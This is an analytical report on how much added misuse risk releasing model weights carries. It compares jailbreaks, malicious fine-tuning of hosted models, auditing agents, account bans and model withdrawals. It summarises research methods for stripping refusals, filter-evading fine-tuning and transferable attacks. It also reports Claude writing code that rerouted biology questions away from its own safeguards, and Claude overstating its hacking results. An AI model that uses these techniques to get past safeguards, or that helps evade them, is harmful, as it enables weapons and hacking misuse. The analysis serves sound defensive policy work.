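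Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did well, but the test left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and these are often the most effective against strong defences. Fable 5's good result is therefore consistent with the reported jailbreak that had led to its suspension the month before. The test also did not check whether the answers were accurate, so it measures how often the models complied more than how useful their answers were.

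According to Timm and colleagues, the weaker companies could fix these flaws with defences that other companies already use and have described publicly. Targeted work can strengthen a model's safeguards. The experienced red-teamer found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, although the newer model was no better in the other areas.

Publishing Grok 4.5's weights would presumably add less risk than publishing Fable 5's if the two were equally capable, because Grok's safeguards prevent less misuse. Weak safeguards on one model also make strong safeguards on others less effective. FAR.AI expects that attackers refused by one model will try others, so someone Fable 5 refuses may turn to Grok. How much this matters depends on whether Grok can give equally good help.

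Open-weight models are not necessarily easier to jailbreak through prompts alone. In *aiXamine* (2026), a set of automated safety tests, two open-weight Qwen3.5 models scored above 99 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. The best closed model, Claude 4.5, scored 98.5, and Gemini 3 scored 70.4. By contrast, The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI set it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Even Qwen's high scores are weak evidence about the added risk of releasing weights, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals without a jailbreak.

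### Whether "every model can be jailbroken" means closed access protects nothing

Both systems that the UK AI Security Institute compared could be broken, but the second was much harder to break. The first required only finding and using a public attack, while the second took hours of work by people who attack models professionally. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It gives no measurement for novices, but inventing a new attack is probably much harder for amateurs than for experts.

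Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a hosted model and 20 of them have the skill to jailbreak it. If those 20 keep their methods to themselves, the safeguards still block the other 980. If the weights were public, all 1,000 could use a copy without refusals. Hosting has less of an advantage if one of the 20 posts a jailbreak that anyone can paste in. The safeguards then block the other 980 only after the provider notices and fixes the flaw.

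The risk from a jailbreak also depends on how much help a person needs. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert trying to build a weapon needs reliable, detailed answers at nearly every step, because they can't fill the gaps or spot mistakes themselves. A single embarrassing answer posted online doesn't meet that standard. They illustrate this with a simplified model of an attack, based on their most successful red-teamer, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step.

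A modest difference in how often two models answer single questions becomes a large one over a long project. Suppose a project has ten steps and each requires a detailed answer. With a hosted model that gives one about 60% of the time, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. With a downloaded model that complies 95% of the time, roughly the rate FAR.AI measured in Llama models without refusals, the chance is 60%, a hundred times higher.

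That calculation overstates how well the safeguards hold, because it assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others. A jailbreak that works for one step is likely to work for others, and an attacker can rephrase a question that fails. A good universal jailbreak removes most of the advantage of closed safeguards while it works. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat universal jailbreaks as the main threat, and consider a reliable one equivalent to having the model without safeguards.

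When an amateur needs a well-defended model's help with a long technical project, "every model can be jailbroken" is a poor argument that releasing the weights adds little risk. The argument is much better when an attacker needs only a few answers, when the developer has done little to prevent that kind of harm, or when the attacker is a government that can employ its own experts. In these cases, hosted safeguards may prevent so little misuse that losing them hardly changes the risk.

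### How open models help people attack closed ones

Releasing weights can also make other companies' hosted models less safe. Models trained in similar ways may share weaknesses, so an attack that someone develops with full access to one model can sometimes work on another. This is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a concern about attackers studying open-weight models.

Researchers have known of attacks that carry over in this way since at least 2023. Sharma and colleagues say that their output classifier mitigates a well-known 2023 technique that uses a model's weights to search for an attack. A weakness that two models share is less useful to an attacker when a separate classifier screens one of them, so these attacks are probably more dangerous to hosted models that rely mainly on refusal training.

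An open-weight model can also help with work that closed models often refuse. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests for their test and to help write the scoring keys. They had three other open-weight models rate the requests because closed models frequently refused. They were trying to improve safeguards, but a malicious team could get the same help. Some participants in Anthropic's bounty programme also used other language models to develop their attacks, although Sharma and colleagues don't say whether those models were open or closed.

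These studies don't show how many successful attacks on hosted models depend on open ones. The strongest attack in them, the automated technique that reliably got past Anthropic's classifiers, needs only ordinary access to the hosted system, so it would exist even if nobody had ever published weights. FAR.AI's own test shows that defenders also benefit from open models.

The spillover still counts as added risk, and a developer could easily overlook it because the harm would appear as misuse of another company's model. It is probably largest for the first open-weight model good enough to help with jailbreaking. Once attackers have DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft and score their attempts, another model of similar ability gives them little more, unless it closely resembles a hosted model they want to break.

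## Whether closed fine-tuning services give away the same thing

Someone using jailbreaks has to get each harmful request past a hosted model's safeguards. If the provider also sells fine-tuning, a customer may be able to remove the model's refusals once and then make harmful requests directly. In 2025 researchers did this to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, at an average cost of about $50 a job. Someone with downloaded weights can do much the same, but a model altered through a service stays on the provider's servers. By late 2026, providers seemed to offer fine-tuning for few of their strongest models.

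### How a service works and where the provider can check

Suppose an insurance company wants a model that answers letters in its house style. Its staff write sample letters with good replies and upload them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. The company chooses a base model, and the provider trains a private copy on its own servers. The company then gets a name for the new model and uses it to send requests through the API. Microsoft, which sells a similar service, doesn't let customers download their tuned models.

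The provider can check for misuse before training, after training and during use. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was new, describes the first two checks. Software scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if the scan finds anything too severe. After training, Microsoft tests the fine-tuned model in automated, simulated conversations and blocks it if it gives harmful answers too often. Hacking is not on Microsoft's list of harms. OpenAI's test after training covers 13 categories, including advice on illegal acts.

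Both companies tell customers which categories they failed. This helps an honest business fix its data, but it also gives an attacker a hint about what to change. If the model passes, the provider can still screen requests and answers, keep records and close the account.

### Attacks from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to the team's summary for Stanford HAI, ten harmful examples and $0.20 were enough to override many of its safeguards. The model then helped with things the examples had not covered, such as writing malware, so the training seems to have weakened its refusals in general. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues altered GPT-4 using training data that looked harmless, which meant that providers could no longer assume a malicious upload would contain recognisably harmful text.

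*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. It scored each model on whether it complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost all of them and none scored above 6%. Afterwards, they rarely refused and all scored above 80%.

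The Anthropic model tested was Claude 3 Haiku, which AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes as the company's most compact. The result is therefore less alarming for Anthropic than it sounds, because it doesn't show what customers could have done with its best models.

In July 2025, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues) extended the work to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Fine-tuning jobs on closed models cost $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours, while jobs on open-weight models took about 15 minutes on high-end processors. In one case, the team removed GPT-4.1's refusals with ten minutes of work and less than an hour of waiting. The $50 average is close to the $58 that Timm and colleagues estimated for finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

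A tuned model was also more helpful than a jailbroken one. Several strong jailbreaks without fine-tuning scored below 60% on every model, while the best fine-tuning attacks scored 80% or more. Fine-tuning also did little damage to general ability. Of the four OpenAI models, only GPT-4.1 mini did noticeably worse on a test of general knowledge.

These scores don't measure whether the harmful answers were correct, and a model can give detailed, confident instructions that wouldn't work. The general knowledge test suggests that the models kept most of their general knowledge, but it measures their usefulness to an attacker only indirectly.

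The services were also poorly defended. OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data, but Google did not. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy and colleagues wrote that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attacks on all three closed models. A better guarded service might therefore give away much less than these did in 2025.

### Why checking one example at a time is not enough

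*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that even better filters have a basic weakness if they judge each message separately. An attacker can assemble training data in which every example is innocent by itself, then use the tuned model through conversations that also look innocent. The harmful information lies in a pattern across the examples, which a filter can't detect without comparing them.

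The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried this on OpenAI's service with multiple-choice questions about making explosives and violating copyright. OpenAI's screening accepted the training data. The fine-tuned GPT-4o then correctly answered 60 of 61 new explosives questions and all 39 copyright questions.

Davies and colleagues also built a stricter monitor, which blocked answers that broke OpenAI's rules or looked suspicious. It barely affected one version of their attack, which still scored 96.7% on explosives, and reduced the other to 82.0%. The monitor worked reasonably well against Halawi's older, already known attacks, which produced stranger-looking conversations, and blocked about two-thirds to three-quarters of their answers.

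The finding is stronger as an argument about filters than as evidence of a practical threat. Each answer is only a choice among four options, so the user must already have a good question and four plausible answers. Davies and colleagues expect that the attack could also produce free text, perhaps with some loss of ability, but they didn't test this. They do not consider the attack the most practical one available.

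Their argument also doesn't rule out checks that look at many examples together. These would be harder to build, because training files can be very large and an attacker can spread the pattern across more examples. But a provider has the whole file and the account's full history, so it can at least try to run such checks.

### Auditing the tuned model

A provider can use an AI model to audit the whole fine-tuning job. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 read the training data, question the target model before and after fine-tuning, run tests on it, and then score the job's risk from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits on each of eight kinds of attack that basic data screening had missed, and 20 on each of five harmless jobs.

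An auditor with the fullest set of tools, which let it examine the tuned model as well as the training data, caught 56.2% of the malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. An auditor that could only read the training data caught 23.1% at the same false alarm rate. Every attack was caught at least some of the time.

It is uncertain how well this would work in practice. Each set-up had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. If the provider tolerated no false alarms, the fullest set of tools would catch only 6.2% of attacks, though a smaller set would catch 45.3%. False alarms are more of a problem when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, an auditor with the headline rates would catch five or six of them and flag about 100 innocent customers. A human reviewer could probably sort through those, but an automatic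 ban would be hard to justify.

Egler and colleagues used Sonnet partly because the safeguards on the stronger Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to work with material about weapons. Hugging Face also ran into refusals caused by safeguards when it investigated its break-in.

A provider can also try to protect the model itself. In *SLDR*, a defence from October 2026, the provider keeps a collection of harmful requests with safe answers and uses it to restore a model's refusals after a customer's training. This relies on the provider holding the weights while the customer supplies only data, because someone with a downloaded model would skip the repair. Other methods train the model in advance to resist malicious fine-tuning. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), one group of these methods becomes less effective as the share of harmful training data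 rises, and researchers have mostly tested it on familiar kinds of harmful data.

Classifiers on the model's answers are probably more useful, because fine-tuning changes the model but not the classifier. In Anthropic's test with chemical weapons questions, classifiers stopped far more jailbreak attempts than refusals did, so a customer who removed the refusals would still face the stronger safeguard. Classifiers might work less well on a tuned model, though, because fine-tuning can teach a model to make harmful answers look innocent. None of these studies tested classifiers as strong as Anthropic's on a tuned model, and none tested identity checks.

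### Which models customers can fine-tune in late 2026

The point Gomes makes about most commercial providers offering fine-tuning was a better description of 2024 than of late 2026.

| Provider | Newest models on offer | Who can start a job in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | Existing customers who still use a tuned model, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 | Invited customers; o4-mini needs no invitation |
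| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Customers generally |
| AWS, for Claude | Claude 3 Haiku | Nobody, since AWS has retired the model |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026 and cut off inactive ones in July. Its *Model optimization* guide lists no models for fine-tuning newer than GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from April 2025, although the company now directs customers to GPT-6 models for ordinary use. OpenAI has not given a safety reason for the closure, which may simply be a business decision.

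Microsoft offers fine-tuning of GPT-5, a model from August 2025, by invitation only, and customers have to ask their Microsoft account team for one, according to its guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. That probably keeps out a stranger with a stolen credit card, but the guide gives no criteria for an invitation, so it is hard to tell how thoroughly Microsoft vets customers.

Google, by contrast, made fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Access to some earlier models seems to have been more limited. In *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer asks for permission to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. FAR.AI tested no Gemini model later than 2.0 Flash, so its results don't show how well Google's current service would resist the same attacks.

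In 2024, AWS was the only company offering a fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude models. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists Claude 3 Haiku as closed to new fine-tuning jobs from March 2026 in the US and most European regions, and as removed from those regions in September. The remaining regions followed in November. It is unclear whether customers can fine-tune any newer Claude model.

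These attacks reduce the added risk of releasing a model's weights only if customers can fine-tune the hosted version. OpenAI doesn't appear to let customers fine-tune its newest models. The attacks might reduce the added risk for Gemini 3.8 Flash, depending on how well Google now checks the training data and the tuned model's answers.

### What a service keeps back

Even a successful attack through a service gives the customer less than a download would. The provider has a record of the customer's account, means of payment and training data. Criminals can use stolen accounts or front companies, but investigators can still examine the uploaded data as evidence. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no such record with the developer.

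The customer can also use only the training methods the service offers. OpenAI's guide lists four: learning from example answers, learning from images, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals without any training by editing the weights directly, which a customer can't do. This restriction hardly matters to someone who only wants to remove refusals, because learning from example answers was enough in FAR.AI's tests.

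The limits on closed fine-tuning services matter more to someone who wants to add a dangerous skill. Microsoft's reinforcement service lets customers write their own scoring code, but that code normally runs without network access and for no more than two minutes. Jobs also pause once they have cost $5,000, although the customer can continue them. The further training that improved GLM-5.2's hacking ability probably needed much more freedom than the service allows.

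Every request to the tuned model also passes through the provider's servers, so an attacker who got past the checks on the training data must still avoid detection for as long as they use the model. If researchers later publish the attack, a provider that has kept its records can search past fine-tuning jobs for signs of it.

A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model can't keep the tuned version or give it away. Tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027, when OpenAI retires the models they are based on. By contrast, when AWS removed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from its service in July 2026, anyone who had downloaded the weights could go on using them, along with any modified versions. A customer with a tuned hosted model could let others use it through their own account, but the provider would see the extra traffic and could shut down everyone's access at once.

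### Who gets the same thing from both

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy et al.) advises companies to treat the release of any fine-tunable model as the release of its "evil twin", an equally capable version that helps with anything. This is sensible advice for testing, because a company that sells fine-tuning should know what its model can do without refusals, since a customer may remove them. But it matters a great deal whether that version stays on the company's servers or anyone can run it on their own.

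Closed fine-tuning and open weights are most alike for someone who needs a few answers quickly and doesn't mind leaving a record. With a service as lightly guarded as those of early 2025, this person could fine-tune a model to comply within hours and get their answers before anyone looked at the account, so a later ban would come too late to stop them.

A closed fine-tuning service and downloadable weights are much less alike for someone whose project takes months. On the service, this person has to get past the checks on the data, the tuned model and its answers, and then avoid attention through hundreds of conversations. Someone who downloads the weights faces none of these obstacles. The difference is also large for anyone who needs millions of outputs, since heavy use of a hosted model costs money and attracts notice.

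An amateur may also do better with open weights, because modified copies are easy to find. Nobody can post a modified GPT-4.1 for others to download, so each attacker must either get a malicious fine-tuning job through the service or find someone willing to share an account. FAR.AI's ten minutes of work came after months of research on these attacks, and a beginner would probably need longer.

A government weapons programme could get a fine-tuning job past most of a service's checks, but it would be sending its questions to a foreign company that keeps records. It therefore has good reason to prefer a model it can run in secret. It is also the kind of attacker most likely to want training methods that no service offers.

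How much a fine-tuning service reduces the added risk depends on how many attackers can use it successfully. In the earlier example, an unrestricted model led to 100 more successful attacks, and hosted safeguards prevented 90 of them. If a fine-tuning service gave a tenth of the attackers something as good as the weights, hosting would prevent only 81 attacks, so releasing the weights would add 81 instead of 90. If it gave half of them the same thing, release would add 45. The added risk falls only because hosting has become more dangerous, and a provider can reverse that by guarding the service better or closing it.

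## What monitoring, bans and withdrawal achieve

Jailbreaks and malicious fine-tuning get past safeguards that act before the user has an answer. A provider that has kept the weights can still act afterwards. It can look for patterns of misuse across many requests, ban the accounts involved, and warn victims and the authorities. It can repair the flaw, limit the model to vetted users or switch it off. A developer can't do any of this when people run their own copies privately. How much harm these measures prevent depends on how soon the provider notices the misuse and what users do after a ban.

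### An espionage campaign in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

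Each task the group gave Claude looked legitimate by itself, so checks on single requests were of little use. The group was eventually exposed by its sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second. A provider can see such a pattern only if it monitors whole accounts over time.

Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the group had succeeded in a handful of intrusions and had taken data, including passwords. Anthropic doesn't estimate the damage to the victims. It found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams, and banning an account doesn't remove intruders already inside a network. The warnings may therefore have helped more than the bans, because a victim who knows about an intrusion can change its passwords and look for what the intruders left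 behind. If the group had used a downloaded model, the developer would have had no record it could use to warn anyone.

Anthropic doesn't discuss whether the group could have moved to an open-weight model. The group had built its system mostly from ordinary open-source security tools, so replacing Claude with another model was probably feasible. The results would probably have been worse at first. Even Claude overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and a weaker model would presumably have made more such mistakes. But the UK AI Security Institute later put the best open models only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If the lag was similar in 2025, the group could have downloaded a model as good as the one it lost by about spring 2026. The ban would then have delayed the group by months, which would have helped only those potential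 victims who improved their defences in that time.

### Biological research in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and it describes no finished weapon or injuries. Before they were detected, the users had received help with grant applications, study design, data analysis and writing.

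The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Such work can help both vaccine developers and weapon makers, but the application came from civilian researchers and proposed doing the work at a military institute. The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, but Anthropic still investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services.

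Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

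The bans failed to keep this operator out. The classifier did better, since it forced the platform to send its most sensitive questions to other models. Anthropic says the first fallback was a competitor's model but doesn't say whether any of the alternatives were open-weight. An open-weight model could probably have done the editing. It is harder to say whether one could have given equally good scientific advice.

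In the second case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help to a project in its early phases. The best open-weight models of May 2026 could probably have given similar help without leaving a record, yet the researcher stayed with a hosted service. So people don't always switch to open weights when they would benefit, perhaps because a familiar service is more convenient.

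Classifiers largely let the other three cases through. In one, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The last two concerned venoms and toxins with possible medical uses, and Anthropic banned those users in May for evading its regional restrictions. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge what a professional scientist intends. It now thinks it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users.

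These disclosures don't show what share of misuse Anthropic catches, because nobody can count the cases it missed. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, and it sells the service whose monitoring it describes. The unflattering details, such as the operator's quick return, are therefore more credible than any general claim that monitoring works.

### What users keep after a ban

The same disclosure covers many operations outside biology. They differ a good deal in how much a ban achieved.

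| Operation, according to Anthropic | What had happened before the ban | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles, most with little real engagement | No sign of an audience beyond the network |
| A lone activist attacking European political organisations | Intrusions into at least 14 of 42 targets | An estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of stolen data |
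| A group in Yemen developing guided weapons | Guidance software and a rocket test that apparently failed | A simulation toolkit that works offline |
| A consultant working for Mali's state intelligence service | A system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards | The whole system, which runs on local models |
| Alibaba training its Qwen models on Claude's answers | More than 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026 | A second pool of accounts, to which Alibaba quickly moved |

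Bans seem to work best against someone who needs the model every day, such as the operator of a network of fake news sites. They do much less once the model has helped build something that works without it. In Mali, the ban stopped the consultant from using Claude to develop the surveillance system further, but Anthropic acknowledges that the ban had no effect on the system already in use.

The Malian consultant used Claude for the difficult engineering and a model on the service's own machines to compile files on individuals. A Chinese researcher who built software for targeting air defences also ran a private model alongside Claude. These users may have wanted a strong hosted model for the hard work and a private one for the sensitive work. If Claude's weights had been public, they could have done all of this work in private, and Anthropic would probably never have learned about either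 project.

Banned users can sometimes return with little effort. A man producing fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. The activist in the table ran a month-long campaign entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which made the activity look like theirs. If a provider cuts off a stolen key, the thief can use another, and the company that owned the first key temporarily loses service.

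A user who is caught on one hosted service and switches to another risks being caught again. Anthropic found a political influence operation in Kenya after OpenAI tipped it off about a user who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban. Providers can pass on such warnings only while the user stays on monitored services.

Bans can prevent a lot of harm even if many users evade them. Suppose that 100 criminals would each cause $1 million of damage a month for a year if nobody stopped them, or $1.2 billion in total. A provider bans each of them after two months, when they have done $200 million of damage. If 60 of them return undetected and carry on as before, they add $600 million, so the bans prevent $400 million. If those 60 instead have to use a weaker model and do half as much damage, they add $300 million, so the bans prevent $700 million.

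When the provider can keep people from returning, the second version is closer to what the added risk measures. The comparison assumes that nobody has published equally capable weights, so a user who leaves for an open-weight model must accept a worse one. But a banned user may first try to open a new account with the same provider, in which case the quality of open models hardly matters.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

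Withdrawing a model affects every user at once. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, recorded losing access at 9:59 pm, just over four and a half hours after the order arrived.

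Anthropic complied but argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It wrote that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, and the flaws found in the demonstration were minor ones that other public models could also find.

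Anthropic later proposed judging jailbreaks by four things:

- how far they take a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack they help with;
- how much work it takes to turn them into an attack;
- how easily other people can find them.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its scale is more useful than asking only whether a jailbreak exists, because every model would fail that test.

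The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passed blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also block harmless programming requests more often. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, some users soon complained that the model was blocking basic biology questions too.

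The withdrawal probably prevented very little harm, since other models could already produce the same demonstration. The episode is much better evidence that a provider can withdraw a model within hours than that this withdrawal was worthwhile. Withdrawing a model that quickly would be far more valuable if a universal jailbreak gave criminals the full hacking ability of Mythos 5.

### Kimi K3 and weights that outlast their withdrawal

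Almost six weeks after the Fable order, officials found a much broader weakness in Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released as a hosted model on 16 July. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July under a licence that lets people download, modify and fine-tune them (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026).

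In the four days between the assessment and the release, Moonshot could still have added a classifier for every user, restricted the model to vetted customers or postponed publication. After the release on 27 July, it could add a classifier or restrict access only on its own service. People can remove refusals from downloaded weights, so the only lasting precautions were to publish a less capable model or to wait.

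Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models in the institutes' hacking tests, so weak safeguards on K3 may have mattered less than weak safeguards on Fable 5 would have. But nobody could have shut down K3 after its release, even over a serious flaw, whereas the US government had shut down a heavily guarded model over one narrow flaw. Moonshot later reduced the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro, AsiaOne reported in October, but this did not affect the copies of K3 already in circulation.

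Deleting published weights has failed to take them out of circulation before, even when the developer acted quickly. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published a language model called WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, saying it had accidentally skipped a required toxicity test. People had already downloaded the weights, and they reposted copies that others kept using. The model doesn't seem to have been especially dangerous, so the mistake probably did little harm. But a team that discovered a serious danger a day after release couldn't have gotten the weights back either.

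Deleting Kimi K3's weights might be more effective than deleting a small model's, because fewer people are likely to keep a copy of such a large file. But any company or government that had saved the file could put it back online.

### Privacy, mistaken bans and the power to switch off

A provider can find patterns across requests only if it keeps records of what people ask. Anthropic requires customers' data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, and conceded in its June statement that this "carries real costs for us with customers". The chikungunya case shows why Anthropic wants the records, since the platform had used a service with zero data retention to hide the content of its requests.

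But monitoring also exposes people who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also notes that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets to Claude, and regards this as valuable information for defence. A hospital, a law firm or a dissident might reasonably prefer a model whose use nobody monitors. The added risk includes only harm from misuse, so anyone deciding whether to publish weights has to weigh this loss of privacy separately.

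Providers also ban people by mistake. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the appeals. Based on Anthropic's figures, the share rose to about 11% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. Neither percentage includes people who were wrongly banned and never appealed.

The strongest objection to keeping models revocable is that governments and companies can also revoke legitimate users' access. Americans lost access to Fable 5 too, although the US export-control order covered only foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model and warned that businesses that had built Fable into their products could face interruptions.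 A business running Kimi K3 on its own machines doesn't face that risk.

The motives for such an order can also be hard to judge from outside. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Trump administration by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Whatever the motive, a government can cut off a hosted model within hours, before giving its reasons.

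Heavy use of this power could also drive people towards models that nobody can revoke. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that countries that see Washington restrict access have a strong incentive to build their own models or find less restrictive suppliers. If those suppliers publish weights, the restrictions could eventually increase the misuse they were meant to prevent. A single withdrawal that lasted less than three weeks is too little evidence to tell how likely that is.

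A provider often has milder options than switching a model off. It can send suspicious requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did when Fable 5 returned, or limit the riskiest functions to people it has vetted. Security researchers can apply to Anthropic for looser safeguards. These options leave most customers with a working model, but the provider still decides who counts as trustworthy. Limiting the whole model to vetted partners is stricter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to do this with GPT-5.6. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

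## Cheap private use in harms that need volume

Monitoring works best against people who use a model heavily. Spam, fraud, fake personas, propaganda sites and automated scanning for vulnerable computer systems all need heavy use because most attempts fail. If one recipient in 10,000 falls for a fraudulent message, a criminal has to send about 10,000 messages for each victim. Someone with downloaded weights can generate them without quotas, billing records or a provider who might notice. How much harm this adds depends on whether the work of writing messages was limiting the criminal.

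### Why a single refusal matters less

A refusal can stop someone who needs one dangerous answer, but a spammer can reword the request or skip that message. Many of the messages also look innocent. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) points out that a telephone fraud script may sound much like ordinary telemarketing.

A provider's payment records, request limits and checks across accounts are therefore more useful here than any single refusal. Some providers can also put hidden markers in a model's output so that others can recognise it as machine-made. Tse and colleagues warn that people who run the weights themselves can omit or remove these markers, which makes it harder for social media platforms to spot large volumes of synthetic text.

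Rate limits alone are easy to get around. A campaign of 65,000 posts in two weeks needs about 4,600 a day. Split across 50 accounts, each account would generate about 93 posts a day, which would be unremarkable for a small marketing firm. The limits become useful when the provider can link the accounts, for example through shared payment details.

### What 65,000 posts cost

Puri, a researcher at RAND, estimated the computing power needed to repeat several real campaigns with small open-weight models. In one, a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts posted about 65,000 messages on Brexit over two weeks. Puri assumes 50 to 100 tokens per post. At 75 tokens each, the model would generate about 4.9 million tokens. If each post also needed 500 tokens of instructions and background, the model would process another 32.5 million.

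Prices for this work vary widely. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for GPT-6 Astra, according to *CLASHarness* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 costs half as much, according to *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026). Among open-weight models, Kimi K3 costs $3 and $15 for the same amounts. *Victim as a Service* (2025) lists the older Kimi K2 at $0.60 and $2.50 on Fireworks AI, a third-party host. Users who host a model themselves can rent an H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, for $4.76 an hour, according to *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025).

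| How the campaign runs the model | Model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Closed API | GPT-6 Astra | $569 |
| Closed API | Claude Opus 4.6 | $284 |
| Moonshot's API or a third-party host | Kimi K3 | $171 |
| Third-party host | Kimi K2 | $32 |
| One rented processor for 81 minutes | A small open-weight model | $6 |
| Eight rented processors for 81 minutes | A large open-weight model | $52 |
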